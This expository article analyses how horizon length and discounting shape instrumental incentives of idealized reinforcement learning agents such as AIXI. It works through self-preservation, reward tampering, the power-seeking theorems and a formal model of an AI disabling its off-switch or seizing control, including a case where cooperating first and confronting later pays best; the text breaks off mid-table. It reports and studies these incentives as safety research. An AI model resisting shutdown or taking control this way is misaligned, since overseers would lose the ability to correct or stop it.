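# Horizon length and the instrumental incentives of idealized reinforcement learning agents

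## AIXI, discounting and instrumental incentives

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with agents that learn from reward. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and chooses its actions to make the total as large as possible. Its *horizon* determines how much of the future counts toward that total, which could be only the next reward or every reward for a million steps. An *instrumental incentive* is a reason to bring something about because it helps the agent get reward, not because it is itself rewarded. Staying switched on is the usual example. Most instrumental incentives involve doing something now for the sake of later reward, so one might suspect that an agent with a short horizon would have fewer or weaker ones.

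That suspicion is hard to test on trained systems, because a system that does not resist shutdown may lack either the incentive or the ability. Theorists therefore often work with idealized agents, which take the best available action given what they have observed, so their behaviour depends only on their objective and beliefs. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

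### The loop and the rule

At each time step, AIXI outputs an action, and the environment then returns an observation and a reward. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot that acts by driving its motors and sending data over a network, observes through cameras and other sensors, and gets its reward from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal. The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. AIXI uses the whole history to choose its actions, whereas many reinforcement learning methods assume that the latest observation contains all the agent needs to know. AIXI's environment may also contain traps it cannot escape.

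AIXI does not know its environment, so it plans with a weighted mixture of hypotheses. The hypotheses are all the computer programs that could act as the environment by reading in actions and printing out observations and rewards. Each program is a *world-model*, which determines how likely each observation and reward is after each sequence of actions. AIXI gives a program that is ℓ bits long the weight 2 to the power −ℓ, so ten extra bits reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a thousand. AIXI needs no separate mechanism for learning because, as Hutter puts it in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), it learns by eliminating programs once they become inconsistent with the history. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. An agent that plans with a weighted mixture over all computable environments is a *universal agent*.

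Write a for actions, e for percepts (an observation together with its reward r), q for programs and m for the last step that counts. AIXI's choice at step t is then

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would output exactly this sequence of percepts, including past ones, in response to this sequence of actions. The bracket is the total reward from now until step m. From step m back to the present, each remaining Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action given what the agent will have seen by then. The result is the action with the highest expected total reward. This alternation of averaging and maximizing is called *expectimax*. The calculation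 includes the agent's own later choices and assumes that they will be made to maximize the same total.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) uses chess to explain why an agent should maximize a sum of rewards rather than just the next reward. The agent plays one game after another, makes one move per step and receives a reward only when it wins. If it maximized only the next reward, it would play terribly. It would still play very badly if it were rewarded after every move according to the number of pieces on the board.

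According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI maximizes expected cumulative reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Nobody can run it, because no algorithm computes these weights. Maximizing the average does not guarantee doing well in every environment, which no agent can do. Hutter's counterexample is a pair of environments in which the first action leads to either permanent reward or permanent zero, and the action that leads to reward in one leads to zero in the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also cites proofs that a badly chosen universal prior (a different way of assigning the starting weights) can keep AIXI from ever converging on optimal behaviour. Claims about what AIXI would do therefore assume reasonable weights and enough experience.

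### Cutting off the future, or fading it

Hutter calls the horizon, m, the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model. The theory of induction gives a rationale for the simplicity weights, and the choice of programming language changes program lengths only by a constant, but no comparable argument determines how far ahead the agent should count rewards.

The simplest choice is a *fixed lifetime*, where the agent adds up rewards until step m and ignores later ones. At step t, m − t + 1 rewards remain, so the agent's horizon shortens with each step, and at step m it maximizes only one reward. Hutter's practical objection is that people seldom know the lifetime in advance, since how long they keep a system running depends on how well it performs.

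A *moving window* avoids the problem by always counting the next h rewards, but it has a worse one. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an agent that can collect a single reward at any time, where the reward grows with waiting from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, approaching 1. If the window covers two rewards, the agent waits at step one because collecting at step two looks better. At step two the window includes step three, where the reward is 3/4, so the agent waits again. It keeps waiting forever and gets nothing. Each plan was optimal by the agent's own criterion when it was made, but the agent dropped it a step later.

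Lattimore and Hutter call this *time inconsistency*. They prove that an agent sticks to its plans in every environment if and only if the weights it uses later are the weights it started with, up to a constant factor. This means the relative weight of two future dates must not change as they come closer. A fixed lifetime meets this condition because it ties weights to dates, but a moving window does not. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth seldom have serious problems of this sort, presumably because most games do not reward endless waiting.

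An *episode* is a block of steps during which the agent maximizes only the rewards from that block. Hutter considers environments whose episodes are wholly independent, such as a series of separate games, and shows that an agent that knows such an environment picks the same actions under any horizon at least as long as an episode, because its current actions do not affect rewards in later episodes. The episodic objective matters only where something carries over between episodes, such as information. If an agent is still learning the game, what it finds out in one episode can help it considerably in the next, but an episodic agent gives that benefit no weight.

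The most common choice is *geometric discounting*, which gradually reduces the weight of later rewards instead of ignoring all rewards after a certain point. The agent multiplies a reward k steps away by γ to the power k, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and the reward that directly follows the action counts as zero steps away. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight at γ = 0.9 and about 90% at γ = 0.99. Geometric discounting is also the only time-consistent rule that depends purely on delay, a result that Lattimore and Hutter recover from their theorem and credit to the economist Robert Strotz. In the waiting problem above, an agent with γ = 0.9 values the first four opportunities at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it plans to collect at the third step and follows that plan.

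The discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth as much to the agent as 1/(1−γ) such rewards without discounting. This number is the *effective horizon*, although Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls it the quasi-horizon and uses "effective horizon" for the number of steps that hold half the weight.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Steps that hold half the weight | Effective horizon if a step lasts a millisecond | Effective horizon if a step lasts a day |
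|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 1 | 1 millisecond | 1 day |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 7 | 10 milliseconds | 10 days |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 | a tenth of a second | just over three months |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 | 1 second | about two years and nine months |

The last two columns show that γ alone does not show how far ahead an agent looks. In a controller that acts a thousand times a second, a discount factor of 0.999 covers about one second. A large enough reward beyond the effective horizon can also still determine what the agent does. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon of 100 steps, and it takes 459 steps to cover 99% of the weight. Only a true cut-off, such as a lifetime, a window, an episode or γ = 0, reduces the weight of later rewards to zero.

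From the first AIXI paper onwards, Hutter objected that geometric discounting merely replaces one arbitrary number with another. Slower discounts avoid a preset time scale. If the weight of the reward at step k is 1/(k(k+1)), then at step k half of the remaining weight lies within the next k steps, so the agent looks about a thousand steps ahead on its thousandth step and a million on its millionth. Hutter compares this to people, who at age k usually do not plan for more than perhaps the next k years. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports experiments with a small simulated agent in which the growing horizon changed when the agent went to collect distant rewards. Hutter himself prefers a more extreme discount, whose effective horizon grows faster than every computable function. Such agents are hard to classify as short-horizon or long-horizon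 designs, since the same agent can start out as the first and become the second without being modified.

Letting m go to infinity does not avoid these problems, as Hutter shows under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". In his example, s consecutive days of work earn s squared days of holiday, and the agent receives reward only on holidays. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With a longer life, it is worth working longer first, and an agent with an infinite horizon works forever and never collects any reward. Hutter leaves open whether the horizon hardly matters once it is large enough or will prove a central topic for planning in any AI system.

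### Reach, search depth and memory

"Horizon" here means how far into the future the objective extends. The word can also mean how many steps ahead an agent searches before it acts, which is a matter of computation. A chess program may search only a few moves ahead and then score the resulting position with a rule of thumb. Hutter describes this use of the moving window as a way to keep the search tree small. If the rule of thumb estimates the chance of eventually winning, the program is pursuing a distant goal with a shallow search, so a shallow search is not evidence of a short-horizon objective. In AIXI the two horizons are the same, because the expectimax formula covers every step up to the last reward that counts.

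AIXI's horizon doesn't affect how much of the past it learns from. The formula excludes every program that contradicts the history, whether m is one step ahead or a billion. An AIXI with γ = 0 therefore has the same beliefs as a far-sighted AIXI with the same experience. On some tasks, a short horizon also makes no difference to performance. Hutter notes that in sequence prediction, where guesses don't affect what comes next, an agent that knows the probabilities behind the sequence makes the same predictions whether it maximizes immediate reward or all future reward. A *short-horizon* (or *myopic*) agent may thus predict the distant consequences of its actions accurately but give them no weight.

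### The instrumental convergence thesis

The general argument that capable agents would acquire worrying sub-goals comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its standard form and name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. The thesis is that some intermediate goals raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

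Self-preservation is the clearest case. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it a goal of survival. It is harder to say what AIXI would count as its own death. The robot could also use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire resources, by breaking into computers or robbing banks if those are the best means available and nothing in its goal weighs against them.

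*Reward tampering* means acting on the physical process that delivers the reward instead of doing what the designers meant the reward to encourage. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that most systems would protect their measure of success from corruption, but also considers a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If the robot's goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can raise the number directly without playing chess. AIXI resembles this robot because it maximizes the reward signal it receives, but determining whether it would tamper takes a separate argument.

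Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The argument lacks one for final goals in general, but for the agents considered here, an action by definition promotes the agent's goal to the extent that it raises the expected discounted sum of rewards. Whether an action promotes the goal therefore depends on the discount function. Disabling an off-switch, for example, might promote the goal of an agent with γ = 0.999 and do nothing for an agent with γ = 0.

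Bostrom's argument for self-preservation supposes that the agent has a final goal that "extends some way into the future", and an agent that maximizes only its next reward barely meets that condition. In a footnote, Bostrom allows that a very high discount rate could discourage an otherwise all-powerful agent from investing in new technology. In the next footnote, however, Bostrom argues that an agent that discounts the future exponentially would still never reach a point at which expanding into space stopped being worthwhile, because discounting shrinks the present cost of a probe launched in 100 million years along with the present value of whatever it brings in. Bostrom does not specify in either footnote which investments remain worthwhile at a given discount factor, or whether self-preservation, resource acquisition and reward tampering all respond to the horizon in the same way. Do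 an agent's reasons to do these things grow stronger as its horizon lengthens?

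## How long a horizon makes an instrumental detour pay

A *detour* is a plan that gives up reward now for a position that yields more reward later. For one simple kind of detour, we can calculate the horizon at which it becomes worthwhile with a few lines of algebra. Suppose an agent earns a steady reward of r per step, where r lies between 0 and 1. It could instead earn nothing for k steps, perhaps while building a better tool, buying hardware or disabling an alarm, and then earn 1 per step ever after.

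### The break-even conditions

With geometric discounting, carrying on as before is worth r/(1−γ). The detour is worth γ to the power k, divided by the same 1−γ, because the better income starts k steps late. The common factor cancels, so the detour pays when

$$\gamma^k > r$$

An agent with a fixed lifetime and no discounting compares plain totals. With m steps left, carrying on yields rm and the detour yields m − k, so the detour pays when

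$$m > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

A ten-step detour that doubles the agent's income (k = 10, r = 0.5) is worthwhile if γ is above about 0.933, an effective horizon of 15 steps, or, for an agent with a fixed lifetime, if more than 20 steps remain. A long detour for a small improvement requires a much longer horizon. With k = 1,000 and r = 0.9, γ must exceed about 0.99989, an effective horizon of nearly 9,500 steps, and an agent with a fixed lifetime must have more than 10,000 steps left.

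| Discount factor γ | Longest detour that pays if it doubles income (r = 0.5) | Longest detour that pays if it raises income by a ninth (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | none |
| 0.9 | 6 steps | none |
| 0.99 | 68 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.999 | 692 steps | 105 steps |

The longest detour worth taking grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon. It also depends on the agent's current income, and here discounting differs from a fixed lifetime. A discounting agent that earns only 0.01 per step gains from a ten-step detour at any γ above 0.63, and a γ of 0.63 gives an effective horizon of less than three steps. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps or fewer never gains from the same detour, however low its current income, because the better income would start after the last reward that counts. The inequality doesn't depend on what the agent does during the k steps, so a γ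 low enough to rule out a harmful detour also rules out useful ones of the same length and payoff.

### Shutdown as a second discount factor

Self-preservation differs from the detour above in that the agent protects an income it already has. Suppose it earns 1 per step and humans switch it off for good after each step with probability p. A reward k steps away then arrives only if the agent is still running, which has probability (1−p) to the power k. The agent also multiplies that reward by γ to the power k. Both factors shrink geometrically, so they merge into a single discount factor, γ(1−p), and the agent's prospects are worth 1/(1−γ(1−p)) instead of 1/(1−γ). The difference is what removing the risk would be worth:

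$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}=\frac{\gamma p}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-p))}$$

At a risk of 1% per step, this comes to about 0.02 steps of full reward at γ = 0.5, 0.83 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 909 at γ = 0.999. An undiscounted agent with 1,000 steps left would gain 900, one with 10 steps left would gain 0.44, and one on its last step would gain nothing.

A longer horizon makes safety more valuable because shutdown is more likely to occur within the horizon and the agent loses more reward when it does. As long as the risk p is small compared with 1−γ, a horizon ten times as long makes safety about a hundred times as valuable. Removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth about 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and about 1 at γ = 0.999. When p is large compared with 1−γ, an agent without protection stands to lose nearly all its future reward, so the value of safety grows only in proportion to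 the horizon.

A discount factor can also be read as the probability of surviving each step. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out the standard result that an agent that does not discount, but whose run ends with probability 1−γ at every step, has the same expected total reward as an agent that discounts by γ and runs forever. One of their examples of such an ending is someone shutting down a robot. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies this reading to machinery. A process that makes hourly decisions and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years should have a γ extremely close to 1. That γ is about 0.999998, which gives an effective horizon of some 56 years.

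Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may misrepresent the risk of termination when that risk depends on the agent's states or actions. This dependence is central to self-preservation. An agent with γ = 0.99 that nobody will ever switch off makes the same choices as an undiscounted agent that faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step, as long as neither can affect the risk. If both can disable the off-switch, the discounting agent gains nothing by doing so, while the undiscounted agent increases its expected number of rewards from 100 to infinity. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models discounting as a random stopping time that is independent of the agent's behavior, and survival as a separate process that depends on the agent's policy.

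The merger into one geometric factor also requires a known, constant risk. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on a result by Peter Sozou about agents that are unsure how dangerous their environment is. If the agent's beliefs about the risk rate follow an exponential distribution with mean λ, the chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1+λt), which falls much more slowly than a geometric curve. At a known risk rate of 1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000. If 1% is instead the mean of that distribution, the chance is 1 in 11, because the environment may turn out to be nearly safe. Uncertainty about the risk of shutdown can therefore give distant rewards much more weight than a known risk with the same average would.

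None of this depends on the exact form of geometric discounting. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that more patient agents will give up more to control whether someone presses their shutdown button. A more patient agent demands less later success in return for giving up some success now. Thornley's example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts and whose preferences are consistent and complete. If it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it would also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. A geometric discounter meets that condition at any γ above about 0.495, so the example requires very little patience. The theorem covers interference in either direction, so an agent that prefers being shut down to carrying on would give something up to have the button pressed.

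### A ceiling on what resources are worth

If reward always lies between 0 and 1 per step, as in the detour and shutdown calculations above, the best possible future is worth 1/(1−γ) to a discounting agent. This equals the effective horizon, so no detour can be worth more than that. At γ = 0.99, control of a galaxy is worth at most 100 steps of full reward, or at most 37 if it takes 100 steps to acquire.

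An agent that already does well has less to gain. If rewards are capped at 1 per step and the agent earns r, extra resources can add at most (1−r)/(1−γ), which for r = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 equals 5 steps of maximum reward. Bostrom's argument that an exponential discounter would never stop launching space probes therefore works only if rewards have no ceiling or the probes make existing rewards safer. Without a ceiling, no γ above zero is a safeguard. Even at γ = 0.5, a reward 20 steps away outweighs an immediate one if it is more than about a million times as large.

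Success strengthens the incentive for self-preservation, however. If reward is capped at 1 per step, an agent that earns 1 cannot increase its reward, but it loses more through shutdown than an agent that earns 0.1. An agent at the maximum therefore has little reason to expand but a strong reason to protect what it has, which may in turn require resources.

The gain from protection is also limited, since removing a threat can recover no more than the agent expected to lose to it. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) bases an analysis of human oversight on this limit. It treats the possibility of a human override as a discount on whatever goal the agent has, and derives a stopping rule that no countermeasure is worthwhile once the discount falls below what the agent gives up for the countermeasure divided by its probability of success. By that rule, an agent with γ = 0.9 and a 1% shutdown risk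 per step would not give up even one step of reward for a guaranteed escape, because the risk lowers its expected return by only 0.83 steps of reward. At γ = 0.99, it would give up as much as about 5 steps of reward for a one-in-ten chance of escaping.

### The confrontation question

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) uses this kind of comparison to model takeover. An artificial general intelligence earns r per step under human control, and humans shut it down permanently with probability p per step. At any step it can "confront" by irreversibly disabling the off-switch or otherwise taking control. Confronting always succeeds. The agent loses a one-time amount C and that step's reward, then earns r per step forever with no risk of shutdown.

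With r = 1, cooperation is worth 1/(1−γ(1−p)), as before, and immediate confrontation is worth γ/(1−γ) − C. The agent does better by confronting if C is below the threshold

$$C^*=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

This threshold is the value of removing the risk, minus the one step of reward the agent gives up by confronting. Saklakov calculates a threshold of 48.75 at γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, so the agent would sacrifice almost 49 steps of reward to remove a 1% risk. The same formula gives the other entries here, and a negative number means the agent would not confront even if C were zero.

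| Discount factor γ | Threshold cost at a 0.1% shutdown risk per step | At a 1% risk | At a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.98 | −0.82 |
| 0.9 | −0.91 | −0.17 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 8.0 | 48.75 | 90 |
| 0.999 | 499 | 908 | 989 |

For C = 0, Saklakov solves for the discount factor above which confrontation pays off, γ\* = (1−√p)/(1−p), which is about 0.91 at a 1% risk. The expression simplifies to 1/(1+√p), which corresponds to an effective horizon of 1 + 1/√p steps. If humans shut the agent down once in a million steps on average, an effective horizon of 1,001 steps is enough, far shorter than the expected time until shutdown. The square root arises because the horizon affects the value of safety twice, while confrontation forgoes only one step's reward. Since γ\* never falls below one half, an agent with γ = 0.5 never confronts in this model, even if shutdown is certain after the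 current step. Raising C pushes the threshold towards 1. Saklakov models an aligned agent, whose reward function penalizes seizing power, by making C larger than any possible gain.

These results are hard to reconcile with another of Saklakov's claims, that for almost all reward functions the optimal policy is to remove the shutdown risk. In the model, when C = 0, multiplying r by any positive number doesn't change the optimal policy, and at γ = 0.5 that policy is always to cooperate. Saklakov bases the claim on theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, but, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out, their statement about agents preventing deactivation concerns "average-optimal" agents, which maximize long-run average reward and so don't discount future rewards. Their statement about accumulating resources at γ close to 1 was a conjecture.

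The model is also *stationary*: p, C and the certainty of success never change, so Saklakov can reduce the choice to confronting at once or never. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting lowered C or made success more likely. Let γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, and suppose that C is 60 now but will be only 10 in twenty steps, when the agent is more capable. Confronting now is worth 39 and never confronting is worth about 50, so the stationary test classes the agent as peaceful, but cooperating for twenty steps and then confronting is worth about 76. An agent with a long enough horizon can therefore do best by cooperating at first and confronting later.

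The formula also treats p as fixed. Saklakov adds a game in which humans either trust the agent or shut it down pre-emptively, and concludes that no stable peace exists if confronting humans would leave the agent no worse off overall. But the agent's incentive to confront them depends on p, which the humans choose. If trusting the agent means never shutting it down, p is zero and the agent loses C plus one step's reward by confronting them. Humans could remove the motive by giving up the off-switch, but that hardly solves the problem. Smaller reductions in p also reduce how much the agent would give up to confront them.

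A more basic assumption is that the agent can only lose by being shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to formal shutdown models on the ground that a human request to shut down is evidence that carrying on will end badly, so an agent that receives one may prefer to stop. Clark likewise finds that the incentive can change sign if the agent expects its overseers to catch mistakes it would otherwise make. For a pure reward maximizer, both points apply only to the extent that the bad outcomes or mistakes would reduce its own reward, so a request to stop because it is harming somebody else does not by itself give it a reason to stop.

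### Unknown delays, uncertain success and low prices

The break-even conditions assume that the length of the detour is known. An agent that is unsure of the delay must average over the possibilities, and geometric weights heavily favour the short ones. At γ = 0.99, rewards that start after exactly 1,000 steps keep about 0.004% of their weight. If the delay is equally likely to be 10 steps or 1,990, the average is still 1,000, but the rewards keep 45% of their weight, nearly all of it from the 10-step case. Likewise, with a fixed lifetime of 100 steps, a detour that is sure to take 1,000 steps is worthless, but one with an even chance of taking 10 is not. A short horizon therefore deters plans that are sure to be slow much more reliably than plans that are slow only on average.

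Uncertain success works against the detour. If it succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing, the condition becomes

$$q\,\gamma^k > r$$

For the ten-step detour that doubles income, lowering the chance of success from 100% to 80% raises the required γ from 0.933 to 0.954. If the chance is below 50%, no horizon is long enough, because the expected income after the detour is less than the agent's present income.

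Confrontation is different because cooperating also carries a risk of shutdown. Suppose that a failed attempt means immediate shutdown, C is zero and the ordinary risk is 1% per step. An agent with γ = 0.99 then needs about a 51% chance of success to prefer confrontation, while one with γ = 0.999 needs only about 9%. A longer horizon makes the agent accept worse odds because cooperation eventually ends in shutdown. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) reports the opposite tendency in agents that must keep a budget from running out. They seek risk under short horizons and become risk-neutral or risk-averse as the horizon grows. A long horizon favours the option that better sustains rewards, which may be the risky or the cautious one depending on the environment.

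The amount of reward an agent gives up to take the detour matters most when its horizon is short. Thornley considers impatience a promising way to keep agents from manipulating their shutdown buttons, but only if humans can ensure that manipulation always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent would make. In Saklakov's model, an agent with γ = 0.5 leaves the off-switch alone because it would forgo a whole step's reward to disable it, and removing a 1% risk of shutdown is worth only about a fiftieth of that. If it could disable the switch and earn its usual reward in the same step, it would gain by doing so, as would any agent with γ above zero that faces some risk of shutdown.

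## What the power-seeking theorems say about the discount factor

The calculations above assumed that the agent earns reward while it runs and nothing once humans switch it off. A reward function could instead give more reward for being off than for being on, and an agent with that reward function would have an incentive to be shut down. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known theorems on how common each kind of reward function is. Some of these theorems hold at every discount factor, but the one that covers shutdown most broadly applies to agents that do not discount.

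### Visit distributions and POWER

The theorems apply to *finite Markov decision processes*, which are environments with finitely many states and actions. The agent always sees which state it is in, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. Turner and colleagues keep the states, actions and transitions fixed while varying the reward function and γ.

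The main example for the power-seeking theorems has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. Left and right each lead through an entrance state to a pair of connected states, with no way back to the start. The agent can stay indefinitely in either state of the right pair, but in only one state of the left pair. From the other left state, it must move back on the next step.

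A *visit distribution* lists how much time a plan spends in each state, with a visit k steps from now weighted by γ^k. At γ = 0.9, an agent that goes right and settles in one of the two states makes 1 visit to the start, 0.9 to the entrance and 8.1 to the final state. These add up to 10, the effective horizon. The plan's value is the sum of each entry times that state's reward. The agent's options are therefore the visit distributions it can produce.

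Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do from a state on average across many reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here V\* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from state s under the reward function R, and the average is over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the reward for its current state. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, which keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1.

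Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2 at every γ, since the agent gets the same random reward at every step. Either state of the right-hand pair has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The left-hand state where the agent can stay has a POWER of 2/3 at γ = 0, about 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and 0.58 at γ = 1. Its POWER falls because, when its neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every second step. This doesn't matter at γ = 0, where the agent looks only one step ahead.

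An action that leads to more POWER can be optimal less often than one that leads to less. In another small environment, Turner and colleagues compare two actions at γ = 1 under the same random rewards. One leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. Seeking POWER is therefore suboptimal for most reward functions in that environment. This can happen because POWER is an average of how well the agent could do, while the probability depends only on how often an action is optimal.

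### A vote among permutations

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the average includes only a reward function that rewards the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by comparing each reward function with its own permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. They call the set of permutations an *orbit* and describe the comparison as a vote.

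*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the vote with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that ends when the player dies to a ghost, eats an apple or eats a cherry. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so survival wins the vote four to two. The count is the same for any three different rewards.

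The proofs pair up reward functions by swapping states. In the eight-state example, swapping each left-hand state with a right-hand counterpart turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so among the permutations of any given reward function, at least as many favour right as left. The theorems use "most" in this weak sense, which allows a tie. If the right-hand side also has a worthwhile option with no counterpart on the left, then for at least some reward functions, strictly more permutations favour right than left when γ is between 0 and 1.

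### The theorems by discount factor

Proposition 6.9 covers every γ from 0 to 1. If one action's visit distributions contain a copy of another's, then for most reward functions the first action leads to at least as much POWER and is optimal at least as often. The optimality result also requires that the agent cannot reach the relevant states by any other route. In the example, the proposition ranks going right above going left. But the copy has to match step by step, because visit distributions record when the agent reaches each state. Lengthening the corridor to the right-hand pair by one step would destroy the match, even though the agent would still have more choice there. Turner and colleagues describe these symmetries as hard to satisfy.

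At γ = 0, the agent maximizes only the reward of the next state. If rewards are independent and follow the same distribution in every state, the left and right entrances are equally likely to have the higher reward. The larger choice on the right gives that direction no advantage because it comes after the next state.

A myopic agent can tend towards its own destruction. Turner and Tadepalli consider the opening of the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five actions, and suppose that all except climbing down the ladder are fatal. If each action has its own reward and the agent greedily takes the action with the highest one, it picks a fatal action for about four-fifths of the permutations of those rewards. An agent that cares about where it ends up would climb down for most reward functions.

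The broad results about shutdown are Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14, and both concern average-optimal agents. Only the rewards such an agent keeps getting in the long run count, so the theorem does not require a step-by-step match. It compares sets of long-run behaviours, such as settling in one state or cycling between two, and shows that average-optimal agents tend to end up in the larger set. According to the corollary, they tend not to settle in any one particular state. A robot could still pass through a given spot or idle in a different one, but an agent that enters a shutdown state must stay there, so it tends to avoid entering.

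This result does not extend to discounting agents in general. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* nevertheless presents the ranking of left above shutdown in the eight-state example as valid at any discount factor. A simple reward function shows that it isn't. Let every state pay 0 except one, which costs the agent 1 per visit, and consider the eight places where that penalty could go:

- If the penalty is in the shutdown state, left is better than shutdown.
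- If it is at the left entrance, or in the left-hand state where the agent can stay, shutdown is better than left.
- In the other five places, the two are tied.

Shutdown thus beats left by two votes to one at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. For an agent that maximizes average reward, the vote is tied at one each, because the agent receives the entrance penalty only once. The corollary holds only because average reward ignores such one-time penalties.

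| Discount factor | Result | Condition or status |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | Left and right are equally likely to be optimal | Independent, identically distributed rewards |
| Every γ from 0 to 1 | The action with more options is optimal at least as often (Proposition 6.9) | One action's options must contain a step-by-step copy of the other's |
| Average reward (γ = 1) | Agents tend to end up in larger sets of long-run behaviours and to avoid shutdown (Theorem 6.13, Corollary 6.14) | Similarity of long-run behaviours only; for shutdown, another state to settle in |
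| γ close to 1 | Agents accumulate resources to the detriment of others | Conjecture |

POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. For any single reward function, the set of optimal policies also stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the environment and the reward function. For a useful option a million steps away to affect its choice, an agent would need an effective horizon of roughly a million steps. Turner and colleagues leave the general connection between average-optimal behaviour and behaviour at γ near 1 to future work.

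### How the case for staying on varies with γ

A worked example shows what happens between the two extremes. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of x at every step forever. If the agent stays on, it gets y for one step and then settles permanently in the best of n options, which pays M per step. The rewards x and y and those of the n options are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown is worth x/(1−γ), and staying on is worth y + γM/(1−γ). Multiplying both by 1−γ shows that staying on is better when

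$$(1-\gamma)\,y+\gamma M>x$$

The left side always lies between 0 and 1, and the chance that a uniform x falls below a number in that range is the number itself. The probability that staying on is optimal is therefore the average of the left side. On average, y is 1/2 and the best of n options is n/(n+1), so

$$P(\text{staying on is optimal})=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\gamma\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With three options, this gives 0.5 at γ = 0, 0.625 at γ = 0.5 and 0.75 at γ = 1. The table also includes a case where the agent gets ordinary random rewards for 100 steps before the three options become available. The last column shows the average advantage of staying on over shutting down, in steps of maximum reward.

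| Discount factor γ | Probability with 3 options | With 99 options | With 3 options that open after 100 steps | Average advantage of staying on, 3 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.745 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
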